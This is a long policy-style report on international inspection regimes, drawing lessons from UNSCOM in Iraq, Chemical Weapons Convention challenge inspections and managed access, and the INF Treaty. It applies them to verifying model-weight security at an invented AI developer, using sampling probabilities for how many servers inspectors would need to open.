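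A mixed team would be safer for the United States and China if its members did different jobs. Experts from both countries could help write the test procedures and train the inspectors, but only neutral staff would enter the working site. To test the neutral staff, both governments could first send them to a mock data centre where each side had secretly planted faults. A team that missed most of the faults would not be worth admitting to a real data centre, even if it was neutral.

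## Vetting inspectors and their equipment: the UN commission in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998, was the kind of neutral body that two rivals might hope to use. It answered to the UN Security Council, and its leaders were a Swede and then an Australian. American intelligence services still used it to listen to Iraqi communications, in one operation with the approval of UNSCOM's leaders. In another operation, according to *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999), they hid antennas in UNSCOM's own equipment without telling its chairman. UNSCOM borrowed its experts and machines from governments and had little means of checking either.

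### What UNSCOM borrowed

After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy them, and help the IAEA do the same for Iraq's nuclear programme. Tucker (1996), a former inspector, writes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that UNSCOM could enter any site without notice, take samples and documents, interview staff, fly over the country and install monitoring equipment. Iraq accepted these terms in May 1991 under an implicit threat of renewed war.

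The IAEA already employed nuclear experts, but UNSCOM began with no staff. Its founders expected the job to take about six months, so they asked governments for help. Ewen Buchanan, an UNSCOM spokesman, told the Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that governments provided and paid the professional staff, while UN money paid only for support workers such as secretaries. Britain supplied UNSCOM with computers, the United States with laboratory equipment and Germany with helicopters. Buchanan recalled that a government could deliver computers the day after UNSCOM asked, whereas buying a photocopier through the UN took six months.

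UNSCOM also needed skills that only governments had. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who joined in 1991, pointed out in the Frontline interview *What UNSCOM Achieved* that people who interpret spy-plane photographs for a living work for military or civilian intelligence. From September 1991 the United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane. According to Tucker, UNSCOM told the US government before each flight which places it wanted to photograph. The US government therefore knew which sites interested the inspectors.

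UNSCOM instructed its inspectors to take no orders from their governments. They also signed contracts promising never to reveal their findings to those governments, according to *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999). Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, told Gellman that in 1991 he had stopped American team leaders from reporting directly to Washington. But Buchanan thought leaks to inspectors' home governments were "impossible to police". Many inspectors served for only a few weeks, drew their government salaries throughout and then returned to their old jobs. In January 1999 a senior American official insisted that Americans on the teams had worked only for UNSCOM, but added that Washington debriefed them afterwards.

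Iraq also spied on the inspectors, bugging their hotel rooms and offices. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and head of Iraq's arms programmes, defected to Jordan. When Ekeus came to meet him, Kamel recognised the interpreter as an agent he had placed in UNSCOM, according to a German magazine report that Tucker cites.

### The radio intercepts that UNSCOM approved

Kamel revealed that Iraq had hidden far more than UNSCOM had found, and that the units hiding it also guarded Saddam. Ritter had already proposed listening to Iraqi radio traffic. A Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 gives one of the fullest accounts of what followed. Klevnas reproduced it in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, a post to a mailing list.

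Ekeus approved the operation in 1996. Inspectors carried commercial scanners and recorders into Iraq, and couriers took the tapes to Britain, Israel and the United States, because UNSCOM could not decode or translate them itself. The recordings included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide material. These always arrived too late to help during a visit, but they showed UNSCOM how Iraq hid material. The Post's article and TIME say Israel supplied the scanners, while Lynch says the United States did.

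In March 1998 the United States took over. American officials said carrying the scanners had become too dangerous for inspectors, but Ritter said the United States had pushed Britain and Israel out to control the results. According to TIME, staff of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, entered Iraq as members of an UNSCOM team and hid automatic monitors in everyday objects. The monitors sent what they picked up to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service.

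From then on, UNSCOM saw only what the United States chose to share. The Israelis had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied partial ones, and only to Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, and Charles Duelfer, the American deputy to both chairmen. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to banned weapons and withheld the rest. UNSCOM could not confirm this, and its staff grew so suspicious that American officials arranged for them to examine the raw material at NSA headquarters. Ritter told Lynch that UNSCOM had not received any briefings from the new system before he resigned in August 1998. Officials replied that they had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM. Butler denied having handed the operation to the Americans.

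### The antennas in the camera relays

Gellman's report of 2 March 1999 concerns different equipment, the video cameras that UNSCOM began placing at Iraqi factories and laboratories in 1993. The system eventually covered more than 300 sites. At first the cameras recorded onto tapes, which inspectors collected by road. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations, which let inspectors watch distant sites almost live.

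The United States built the relays. According to Gellman, the technicians who installed and maintained them were intelligence operatives, who hid antennas in the structures to intercept Iraqi military communications. The communications travelled between hilltops in narrow microwave beams that aircraft and satellites could rarely pick up, so the operatives put some relays near important points in the army's network. The main designer worked for military intelligence and led a team that made repeated "maintenance" visits between September 1995 and June 1996. At least two other technicians belonged to the CIA's clandestine service. The designer told UNSCOM so little that its director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed with him repeatedly. Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

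Gellman's sources said that the CIA told Duelfer about the operation so that headquarters staff would not get in the way, but did not tell Ekeus or Butler. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. One American official said that Washington did not want its access to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. The antennas collected ordinary army communications that were of no use to UNSCOM. One of its inspectors said that UNSCOM had no interest in an Iraqi corps's troop rotations.

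| | Radio intercepts | Camera relays |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1996 to 1998 | From about March 1996 until some time before December 1998 |
| Equipment | Portable scanners, later hidden automatic monitors | Antennas hidden in relay stations |
| Who put it in place | Inspectors carried the scanners; US military intelligence staff installed the monitors | US intelligence operatives working as UNSCOM technicians |
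| Who at UNSCOM knew | The chairmen, Duelfer and some inspectors | Duelfer, according to unnamed officials |
| What it collected | Radio traffic of the units that hid weapons and guarded Saddam | Ordinary army communications |
| Evidence | US officials confirmed it | Unnamed officials and documents |

Ekeus told Gellman that the story could not be true. The relays stood in the open under Iraqi control, and Iraqi counterintelligence "were dismantling these stations all the time", so he thought they would have found anything that did not belong. Other evidence suggests that someone was transmitting secretly, but not that the equipment was in the camera relays. UNSCOM technicians had noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals from the ground when U-2 planes passed overhead. Gellman's sources also said that an Iranian agent in Baghdad had reported encrypted transmissions, and that Britain intercepted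 the report and asked the NSA for an explanation in May 1997 but received none.

### What the evidence supports

The United States confirmed the radio intercepts in January 1999. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration argued that UN resolutions called on states to give intelligence to UNSCOM. It blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard its weapons and its leader, which made it impossible to listen for information about the weapons without also hearing about the leader.

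No American official confirmed the antennas on the record. A week before Gellman's report, a State Department spokesman had dismissed charges of spying inside UNSCOM as useful only to Iraqi propaganda. When Gellman asked about the antennas, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department would not repeat any categorical denial. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing of such an operation. Their denials are consistent with Gellman's account, but they would also be consistent with the story being false. Buchanan, who worked for UNSCOM throughout, said two years later that he did not know how much of the spying story was true.

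Ekeus later grew more critical. In Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), broadcast that April, he called the antenna operation a "fatal lack of judgment". According to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002), he publicly accused the United States in July 2002 of having used inspections to learn how Iraq's security services were organised and where Saddam was. Iraq's UN ambassador then circulated a letter, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (Aldouri, 2002), stating that Ekeus had also said Washington placed spies in UNSCOM as experts. The letter is Iraq's own paraphrase, and neither it nor the BBC report mentions the antennas in its account of Ekeus's accusation.

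Ritter's account supports Gellman's only indirectly. Ritter told Frontline that he came across activity in Iraq that looked like American intelligence collection under UNSCOM's cover. He reported it to Duelfer, who warned him to stop looking into it or face trouble with the FBI. Ritter left Duelfer a written memo but did not tell Ekeus, because he put his duty as an American first. He also admitted he might have misread what he saw. By the time he spoke, Ritter had his own quarrel with Washington, since the FBI was investigating his dealings with Israel.

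It is less clear whether the intelligence helped to choose bombing targets. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days, hitting the headquarters of the Republican Guard and of Iraqi intelligence, and the home of the man in charge of both hiding weapons and protecting Saddam. Ritter pointed to a barracks in Tikrit where bombs struck the buildings where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept. He said that only his inspection team had known about the site. Butler strongly doubted this, because the Pentagon had so many other sources. American officials conceded to TIME that the monitors had recorded details of possible targets, but said that these helped "only moderately". Lynch considered the link unclear. The overlap between the inspected and bombed sites is suggestive, but an air force attacking Saddam's security services would have wanted to hit most of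 those sites anyway.

For a government deciding whether to admit inspectors, the confirmed takeover of the radio intercepts is damaging enough, whatever the truth about the antennas.

### Why Iraq obstructed the inspectors

After the 2003 invasion, American searchers found that Iraq no longer had the stockpiles Washington had accused it of hiding. Scholars disagree about why Saddam had stopped inspectors from confirming this. The leading explanation is that he wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to think he might still have the weapons, a strategy called "deterrence by doubt." A rival explanation is that in the late 1990s he was protecting the security apparatus that kept him in power. UNSCOM had begun inspecting that apparatus to find out how Iraq hid things, and on this account he feared that what the inspectors learned would help someone overthrow or kill him.

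Events in June 1996 show why he might have thought so. An UNSCOM team was inspecting sites of the Special Republican Guard, which protected Saddam, while the United States was backing a coup plot that relied on units of the same force. According to Ritter, nine members of the CIA's covert branch were on the team, supplying communications and logistics. Ritter believed they were doing UNSCOM's work and said he had "no direct evidence" that they did anything else. But Iraqi intelligence had penetrated the plot, and one Iraqi told Ritter that the plotters were using the inspectors. By early 1998 Iraq was also intercepting supposedly secure UN calls and faxes and knew that Israel was helping UNSCOM.

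The security explanation fits the places where Iraq resisted hardest in those years, which were often bases and offices of Saddam's guards. It does not fit the whole decade, because Iraq was concealing a biological weapons programme until 1995. That gave UNSCOM good reason to be suspicious when Iraq later blocked inspectors from entering a site. The two explanations are compatible, since Saddam could have feared assassination and also wanted his neighbours to wonder what weapons he had. But if fear for his safety was a large part of why Iraq resisted, inspecting the guards more aggressively would have produced more obstruction even when there was nothing left to find.

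A refusal would be just as ambiguous at an AI developer, whose security staff may also protect executives, personnel files or government projects.

### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The spying reports were one cause, but Iraq had also already shut the inspectors out, and the council's permanent members disagreed about sanctions and the bombing. The reports also affected the design of the new body. According to Springer, a review panel that included 11 UNSCOM representatives had recommended in March that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible.

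The organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) followed that advice for most staff and placed them under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any government. UNSCOM had given its inspectors much the same instruction, so the main change was in who hired and paid them. According to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, its funding came from a small share of Iraq's oil revenue. UNSCOM had also received oil money from 1996, but governments had continued to pay its experts.

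States could now give UNMOVIC intelligence but were supposed to receive none in return. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, had previously run the IAEA. International Information Programs, a US government information service, quoted him as saying that an inspectorate should have several sources, because some would supply disinformation, and should handle their intelligence securely, because otherwise states would hold back their best material.

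UNMOVIC's inspections lasted only from November 2002 until just before the invasion in March 2003, too short a time to show that the changes worked. A UN contract cannot stop a determined spy, but it removes the ordinary pressure on an inspector whose next promotion depends on the government that lent them.

### Checks for inspectors and devices at an AI site

Better employment rules would not by themselves have revealed an antenna inside a relay station. If an AI agreement leaves monitoring devices in a data centre, such as cameras on the doors of rooms that hold weights, the host has to vet the devices as well as the people. Permanent devices need stricter rules than the instruments inspectors carry in and out, because permanent devices stay after the inspectors leave and will need repairs for years.

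The inspectorate should employ and pay everyone who touches a device, including repair technicians, who were the alleged spies in Gellman's account. The host should be able to refuse any of them, as it can an inspector, and they should declare every government and contractor they have worked for. Any expert the inspectorate has to borrow should stay off the working site, like the rivals' experts in a mixed team. Ritter took his suspicions only to a fellow American, so the inspectorate should require any inspector who suspects spying to report it to the head of the inspectorate and to an official of another nationality.

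The inspected side also has to limit what a supplier can hide. The inspectorate can deliver more identical devices than the site needs and let the host choose at random which to take apart and which to install. For example, the host might dismantle four of twelve devices and install the other eight. If the supplier has tampered with three of the twelve, the host has about a 75% chance of opening at least one of them. With only one tampered device, the chance falls to 33%, but the supplier cannot know whether that device will end up anywhere useful, because the host also decides where each one goes. In Iraq, by contrast, American operatives chose locations near military communications, according to Gellman's sources.

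Opening a device helps only if the host can recognise what should not be there. Ekeus assumed that Iraqi technicians would have found an antenna, but if Gellman is right, they missed it. An altered chip would be much harder to spot. The devices should therefore be as simple as possible, and the host should have the full design and a spare for comparison. Ideally, neither state would be the only manufacturer.

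The inspecting side, in turn, worries that a host that opens a working monitor alone could make it report whatever the host likes. Devices in service should therefore carry seals from both sides, who should open them only together. A dismantled device should never go back into use. When a device breaks, the inspectorate can replace it with another from the checked batch instead of repairing it, which avoids long maintenance visits. A software update can give a device a new function without anyone opening it, so both sides should test each update on a spare before it reaches the site.

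The inspectors and the host also have to agree on what information may leave the site. In Iraq, UNSCOM's raw recordings went abroad because it could not analyse them itself. An AI inspectorate therefore needs its own analysts, preferably working at the site. A monitor that answers twenty yes-or-no questions a day sends out twenty bits. A modest video feed of two million bits a second sends out about 170 billion bits a day, which leaves far more room to hide a stolen secret. The monitor can sign its answers cryptographically to prove that nobody has altered them, and leave them unencrypted so that the host can read them all before releasing them.

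The inspectors' hardware should also stay behind when they leave. According to TIME, UNSCOM's departing staff carried the hidden monitors out of Iraq in their baggage in December 1998 so that the Iraqis would never find them. If AI inspectors had immunity like that of chemical weapons inspectors, the host might have no right to search their baggage. The agreement should therefore require the two sides to jointly destroy, on site, any device that has a memory.

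All this would make an inspectorate slower and more expensive than UNSCOM, which found much of what Iraq was hiding partly because it could borrow what it needed within days. Buchanan did not think UNSCOM could have done anything without governments' involvement. But Iraq was moving evidence around in trucks, while a developer's security arrangements mostly stay where they are, so two states could spend several months checking a batch of monitors without losing much. That delay would be harder to accept for a short-notice visit after a suspected theft, so the inspectorate would need a stock of devices for such visits that both sides had checked in advance.

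## Limiting what inspectors may see: managed access

Even honest inspectors with clean equipment remember what they see, so the host needs to keep some things out of sight. Managed access is a set of rules that lets the host hide sensitive things if it offers other proof that they are not violations. A paper for the NPT Review Conference (2010), a meeting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's members, describes it as a way of admitting "uncleared" people to sensitive facilities.

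The most detailed rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991), written while the treaty was still being drafted, noted that the US administration increasingly wanted a limited right to refuse inspections to protect military secrets. Under the final text, the host cannot refuse an inspection but can negotiate what inspectors see once they arrive.

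### A challenge inspection from request to report

The procedure is in Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. In the table, "arrival" means the team's arrival at the agreed point of entry, usually an airport.

| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A state names the site, its concern and its evidence | The director-general acknowledges it within 1 hour |
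| Notice | The host learns which site the team will inspect | At least 12 hours before arrival |
| Perimeter offer | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival |
| Transport | The host takes the team to the boundary | 36 hours after arrival |
| Perimeter bargaining | If talks fail, the host's boundary becomes final | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
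| Exit monitoring | The host records departing vehicles until inspectors take over | Starts within 12 hours of arrival |
| Briefing | The host explains the site and the team writes a plan | Before access |
| Access | The team goes inside | 108 hours after arrival |
| Inspection | The team looks, samples and interviews | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| Departure | The team leaves the country | As soon as possible |
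| Report | The team sends a preliminary report, then a draft, then a final version | 72 hours after its return, then 20 and 30 days after the inspection |

The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to stop an inspection request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes the votes of three-quarters of all council members, and neither state involved may vote.

The requesting state draws the first boundary, at least 10 metres outside any building. Any alternative boundary the host proposes must contain that whole area, so the host can enlarge the site but not shrink it. A host might want a larger site to keep waiting inspectors away from a sensitive building, or to give them more places to search. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) records a 2002 workshop where experts discussed both motives.

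A host that delays as long as possible can spend 36 hours on transport and 72 on negotiation, the full 108 hours allowed. With the minimum notice, it has five days between learning of the inspection and admitting inspectors. The limits are shorter for sites the host has already declared under the treaty.

Meanwhile, inspectors can watch the exits from a band up to 50 metres wide around the boundary. They may photograph traffic and look inside departing vehicles, subject to managed access. They may not search people, personal cars or anything entering the site. According to Tucker, the OPCW regards the host's own monitoring before inspectors arrive as "utterly lacking in credibility".

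At the briefing, the host must provide a scale map of all the structures and can point out what it considers sensitive. The team then shows the host its plan, and should start with the least intrusive methods it finds acceptable. The team's final report must assess how much access the host gave. The host can ask the OPCW to keep confidential details out of the version other states receive, but the OPCW decides whether to do so.

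### What the host may hide and what it owes in return

The convention lists several protective measures, and allows others:

- removing sensitive papers from offices
- covering displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- logging off computers and switching off data displays
- limiting chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals, or what they break down into, are present
- letting inspectors choose a set number or share of buildings or rooms at random
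- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to part of the site.

The host still has to allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, and may not use these rights to conceal a violation. It must also make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. But the treaty requires only an effort, so a host can meet its obligation and still leave the inspectors in doubt.

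Limiting what inspectors see can weaken their evidence, as it does in chemical analysis. The inspectors' equipment runs software with five levels of "blinding", each hiding more of the result. At the highest level, it reports only whether a chemical from the treaty's most restricted list is present. The chemist cannot see which chemical it found, how well the sample matched, or even whether the machine is working properly. The software also misses new poisons not on the treaty's lists. The workshop's experts preferred to run the full analysis with the host watching, which would give inspectors better evidence but also reveal more about the host's chemistry.

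### Practice inspections in Britain and the United States

Britain started testing these ideas before the treaty existed. A Foreign Office minister presented the programme in Geneva in June 1989 (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1989). By November 1990, a defence minister told Parliament, Britain had completed six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years (Hansard 1990). They tested whether Britain could show that it was complying while protecting its secrets, particularly at sensitive sites. The government published its analysis in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990) and was still holding such exercises in June 1999 (Hansard 1999).

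John Walker of the Foreign Office summarised the lessons for the 2002 workshop, reporting that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided", as long as the host limits the access and prepares carefully. He advised hosts to find the right answer instead of guessing, and to be open wherever there was nothing to protect, because openness made inspectors more willing to believe them. But hosts who were too helpful made inspectors suspect they were being led.

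Walker's list does not mention any leaked secrets. This is only weak evidence that the method is safe, since a government that lost a secret in an exercise would be unlikely to say so publicly. A practice team also has less reason to look for secrets than a rival's inspectors would have.

American military sites were less forthcoming. The workshop's experts ranked the sites' briefings for practice inspections among the worst they knew of, because the hosts tried to reveal as little as possible. Inspectors who learn nothing from a briefing begin the visit suspicious and have to ask for more access to find out the same things, so withholding information may be less safe than a host thinks.

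The exercises also exposed problems that goodwill would not solve. At one commercial chemical plant, the practice inspection coincided with a change of shift, and dozens of vehicles left at once. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and trucks carrying drums, and anyone could have driven documents out in a private car. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three-quarters of what they heard. Most practice teams had around ten people, but a large site might need several times as many.

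Later work moved on to nuclear sites. The US Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) covers a series of managed access exercises between 2000 and 2015. Britain and Norway have run their own since 2007, including a practice monitoring visit in Norway in June 2009, according to UKNI (2012), an account of their joint initiative. These exercises helped the three countries develop procedures, but because the countries are allies, the exercises provide little evidence of what happens when a host believes that inspectors want to steal its secrets.

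Iraq provides some evidence of that. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, a chapter of Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, describes limited-access rules that Iraq negotiated for sites it called sensitive. As soon as Iraq declared a site sensitive, the chief inspector could enter with an Iraqi escort to make sure nobody moved anything or destroyed documents. But at national security sites, Iraq would keep the "most secret rooms" closed altogether. The first rule is worth copying, but the second undermines the arrangement because a host with something to hide would put it in one of those rooms.

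### An inspection that no state has requested

No state requested a challenge inspection between the convention's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). When states worried about chemical weapons in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere, the OPCW ran special missions instead.

There may now be an occasion for a challenge inspection. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the OPCW's executive council was examining allegations that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons such as chlorine. Some states had asked for explanations under Article IX, which also provides for challenge inspections, and the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Neither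 article mentions a request for a challenge inspection.

All the evidence about Part X therefore comes from exercises. Nobody knows whether a hostile host would keep to the deadlines, whether 84 hours would be enough, or how much a determined team could learn despite the covers. Even the short notice is doubtful in practice. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where a team should enter the country, and 107 had given no information about the radio frequencies it could use.

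The lack of requests could mean that the threat of inspection deters cheating, or that states consider requests too risky. A request may expose the intelligence behind it, and it invites a request in return. In 2002 the United States was accusing Iran of violating the convention but had never asked for an inspection.

If one AI power demanded a challenge inspection of another, the other would almost certainly retaliate, so the right to demand one could go unused there too. An agreement should not depend on that right. If each side had to accept one or two scheduled visits a year under the same managed-access rules, either could send inspectors without making an accusation, and both would learn before a crisis whether the rules worked.

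### The same procedure at an AI developer

In an invented example, a developer called Larch has promised that no single person can copy the weights of its best model. Forty servers can release a copy, and each is supposed to require approval from two people. Four of them require only one, but the inspectors do not know this.

The rival state asks to inspect the approval rule at Larch's main data centre. It names a single rule because, as the workshop's experts warned, a vague mandate leaves doubts no matter how much the host cooperates. But a precise accusation may show Larch how the rival got its information, particularly if the rival had a source inside the company.

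Larch then has up to five days before it must let the team in. It could correct four server settings in minutes and change them back when the inspectors leave, whereas a factory might struggle to remove every trace of a banned chemical within five days. Larch should therefore have to preserve its settings and change records from the moment it receives notice. As in Iraq, one inspector could go in early with an escort, here to watch Larch seal a copy of the records. Larch must still be free to repair weaknesses during the wait, because known weaknesses should not stay open while foreign officials are nearby, but it would have to record each repair.

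The two sides would do better to define the perimeter as a list of every system that can release a copy of the weights than as a line around the building, because Larch may also keep weights elsewhere. Larch might then pad the list, much as a host can enlarge a chemical site. If it added 40 servers that all worked properly, inspectors who opened ten would have only a 42% chance of finding a defective one, down from 70%. The inspectors therefore need the right to reject systems that do not belong on the list.

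Ownership could cause further delay. In the United States, the government needs a criminal warrant to inspect private property if the owner refuses, and a separate warrant for each owner who refuses. An AI developer may rent machines from one company that are housed in a building owned by another, so Larch's government should get both owners' consent when it signs the agreement.

Exit monitoring needs the most redesign. At a chemical plant, inspectors look for drums and tankers, which are hard to hide, but an AI developer's employee could carry model weights out in a pocket or send them over a network. Inspectors cannot watch all of Larch's network traffic, because the harm from what it would expose would far outweigh the benefit of the visit. They can still check that the seals on the preserved records are intact and that someone has accounted for every change to the 40 servers.

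For the briefing, Larch prepares a simple diagram of the approval process and has its counterintelligence advisers check it. The diagram shows that two people must approve a copy but leaves out suppliers, network addresses and alarm locations. Staff wear numbers instead of names.

Before the inspectors enter, Larch clears the desks, covers the whiteboards and logs off every screen that the check does not need. The inspectors choose servers by drawing numbers in front of both sides. At each server, an employee submits a request with only one approval for a copy of a harmless dummy file. One inspector watches whether the server rejects the request, while the rest of the team stays outside the room. A sound server should reject it, and the inspector does not need to see how it does so.

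The team records only which servers passed, how many it tested and what it could not examine, and then leaves. Under the convention, the host can ask for copies of the inspectors' notebooks, according to Tucker. Larch should have the right to read the notes before the inspectors take them out of the building.

The convention's reporting schedule leaves Larch too little time to repair a failure before its rival learns of it. The inspection team must file its preliminary report within 72 hours of returning home, and the requesting state receives it soon after. An AI agreement would therefore need a later deadline.

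### How many systems to open

If the inspectors choose five of the 40 servers, the first has a 36 in 40 chance of being sound. If it is sound, the next has a 35 in 39 chance, and so on:

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 = 0.57

They therefore find at least one of the four defective servers 43% of the time. The last column below covers the case where only one server is defective.

| Servers opened | Share of servers seen | Chance of finding a defect if 4 are defective | Chance if 1 is defective |
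|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 43% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% | 25% |
| 17 | 42.5% | 90% | 42.5% |
| 20 | 50% | 95% | 50% |

Random selection works well when a fault is fairly common. Opening ten servers gives inspectors a 70% chance of finding a problem and leaves three-quarters of the servers closed. In the moderate example from Coe and Vaynman's model, opening six servers in addition to outside monitoring would raise the total chance of detection to about 65%, and opening ten would raise it to 79%. Both are within the range of 63% to 81% that a deal needed.

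The trade-off is much worse for a single fault, because the chance of finding it is no better than the share of servers that inspectors open. They would have to open 19 to reach the bottom of that range, and they would learn so much more in doing so that the trade-off would also be steeper. Random selection can therefore show that Larch generally follows its rule, but it cannot rule out one weak server, which may be all a skilled thief needs.

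These figures also assume that inspectors recognise every defective server they open. If the covers hide so much that inspectors recognise only half, opening ten gives a 42% chance instead of 70%. Larch and the inspectors should therefore work out the combined effect of the protective measures before agreeing to them, because two measures that look reasonable separately can together remove most of the check's value.

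Random selection also requires the systems to be comparable. In the workshop's imaginary inspection, a host let inspectors into five of the 15 rooms in a secret research laboratory, chosen at random. If one room had held the banned work, the inspectors would have had a one in three chance of finding it. Some of the experts thought this misused the method, which works best for spaces that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Several would have let the team walk past all 15 open doors before choosing five.

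Random choice suits Larch's 40 servers because they all do the same job, but not a defence that exists only once, such as a central alarm system. Letting inspectors look over everything before they choose would be riskier at Larch than in a laboratory, because they would see how the defences fit together.

### When hiding something leaves nothing to check

Inspectors at a chemical plant can learn a lot about equipment they are not allowed to see. If the host covers a reactor to protect its design, the inspectors can still test the waste water or a wipe from a nearby surface for a banned chemical. They can analyse only a handful of samples in 84 hours, but each is physical evidence that does not depend on the host's word.

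Other treaties also rely on physical facts. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, escorts could refuse to open a container with any dimension under two metres, as Greco explains. The treaty limited large weapons such as tanks, so inspectors lost little by leaving such containers closed. A size rule like this could not work for model weights, which fit on a device small enough to carry.

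A security control may leave no evidence outside its cover. Whether anything remains to be checked depends on what Larch has claimed.

| Larch's claim | What it would want to hide | What inspectors could still check |
|---|---|---|
| A server refuses to release a copy on one approval | The server's design and settings | Whether it refuses a test request |
| No server outside the list holds the weights | What the other servers do | Almost nothing, since any hidden server might hold them |
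| Alarms would notice a large copy leaving | Where the alarms are and what sets them off | One demonstration, which covers one case |
| The site could stop a leading intelligence service | How all the barriers work together | Very little beyond Larch's own account |

Managed access works well for the first claim because inspectors can watch what the server does without seeing how it works. It fails for the second because Larch is claiming that something does not exist, and that thing could be behind any cover. The fourth claim, about SL5, depends on the details that Larch has most reason to hide.

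Britain's finding that no building was too sensitive for some access does not settle this, because the secrets in those buildings mostly had nothing to do with chemical weapons. The host could hide them and still let inspectors check for chemical weapons. The convention's protection for confidential information also depends on that separation, as it covers information "not related to chemical weapons". If an AI agreement replaced "chemical weapons" with "security", Larch could hide its customers' data and its research plans but not its alarm settings, which are related to security. Negotiators would have to let the developer hide details that are relevant to the inspection but dangerous to reveal, and specify what it must show instead.

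A developer could abuse such a broad right, so the inspectors' report needs a third verdict besides pass and fail. If Larch covers a control and cannot offer any other proof, the inspectors should record the claim as unverified and should not treat the covering as a sign of guilt.

The two sides can avoid some of these results by reviewing the claims before the first visit and listing what evidence would remain once everything sensitive was hidden. For some claims, a cryptographic proof might replace direct observation. If neither side can name any evidence for a claim, they should leave it out of the inspection, because inspectors may otherwise accept a brief, partial look as proof.

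## Limiting instruments, routes and numbers: missile and overflight treaties

Chemical challenge inspections went unused, but American and Russian officials visited each other's missile sites for most of the period from 1988 to 2020. From 2002 they also flew over each other's territory with cameras. Both governments assumed that some of the visitors were spies, but admitted them under treaties that limited which instruments they could use, where they could go and how often they could come.

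### Living at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Besides inspecting bases, each side could station up to 30 resident inspectors outside one missile plant in the other country, for up to 13 years. The United States ran its side of the inspections through a new On-Site Inspection Agency, whose official history, republished in 2019, describes both plants.

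The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals. The plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-25 had three stages rather than two, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, compared with 2.87 metres in the SS-20. The inspectors therefore needed to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

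The inspectors could not enter the plant. They patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter, watched the exits and measured any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year they could also choose a canister and have the Soviets open it.

Eight openings were enough to make large-scale cheating risky. In a hypothetical year when ten of the 80 missiles shipped were disguised SS-20s, inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have had about a 67% chance of finding at least one. They would probably have missed a single disguised missile, but one extra missile would hardly have changed the military balance. At an AI developer, one weak server could matter far more, so the same quota would give much less reassurance.

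The Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until 1987. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Soviets could inspect only those with cargo at least as large as the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. They checked the cargo with a measuring tape and a fixed rod. The treaty allowed them an X-ray machine, but they chose not to install one.

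### The dispute over the X-ray scanner

The Americans did install one at Votkinsk, a large machine called CargoScan that X-rayed a missile inside its railcar to measure the second stage. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, equipment and operating procedures, and it was not ready for use until early 1990.

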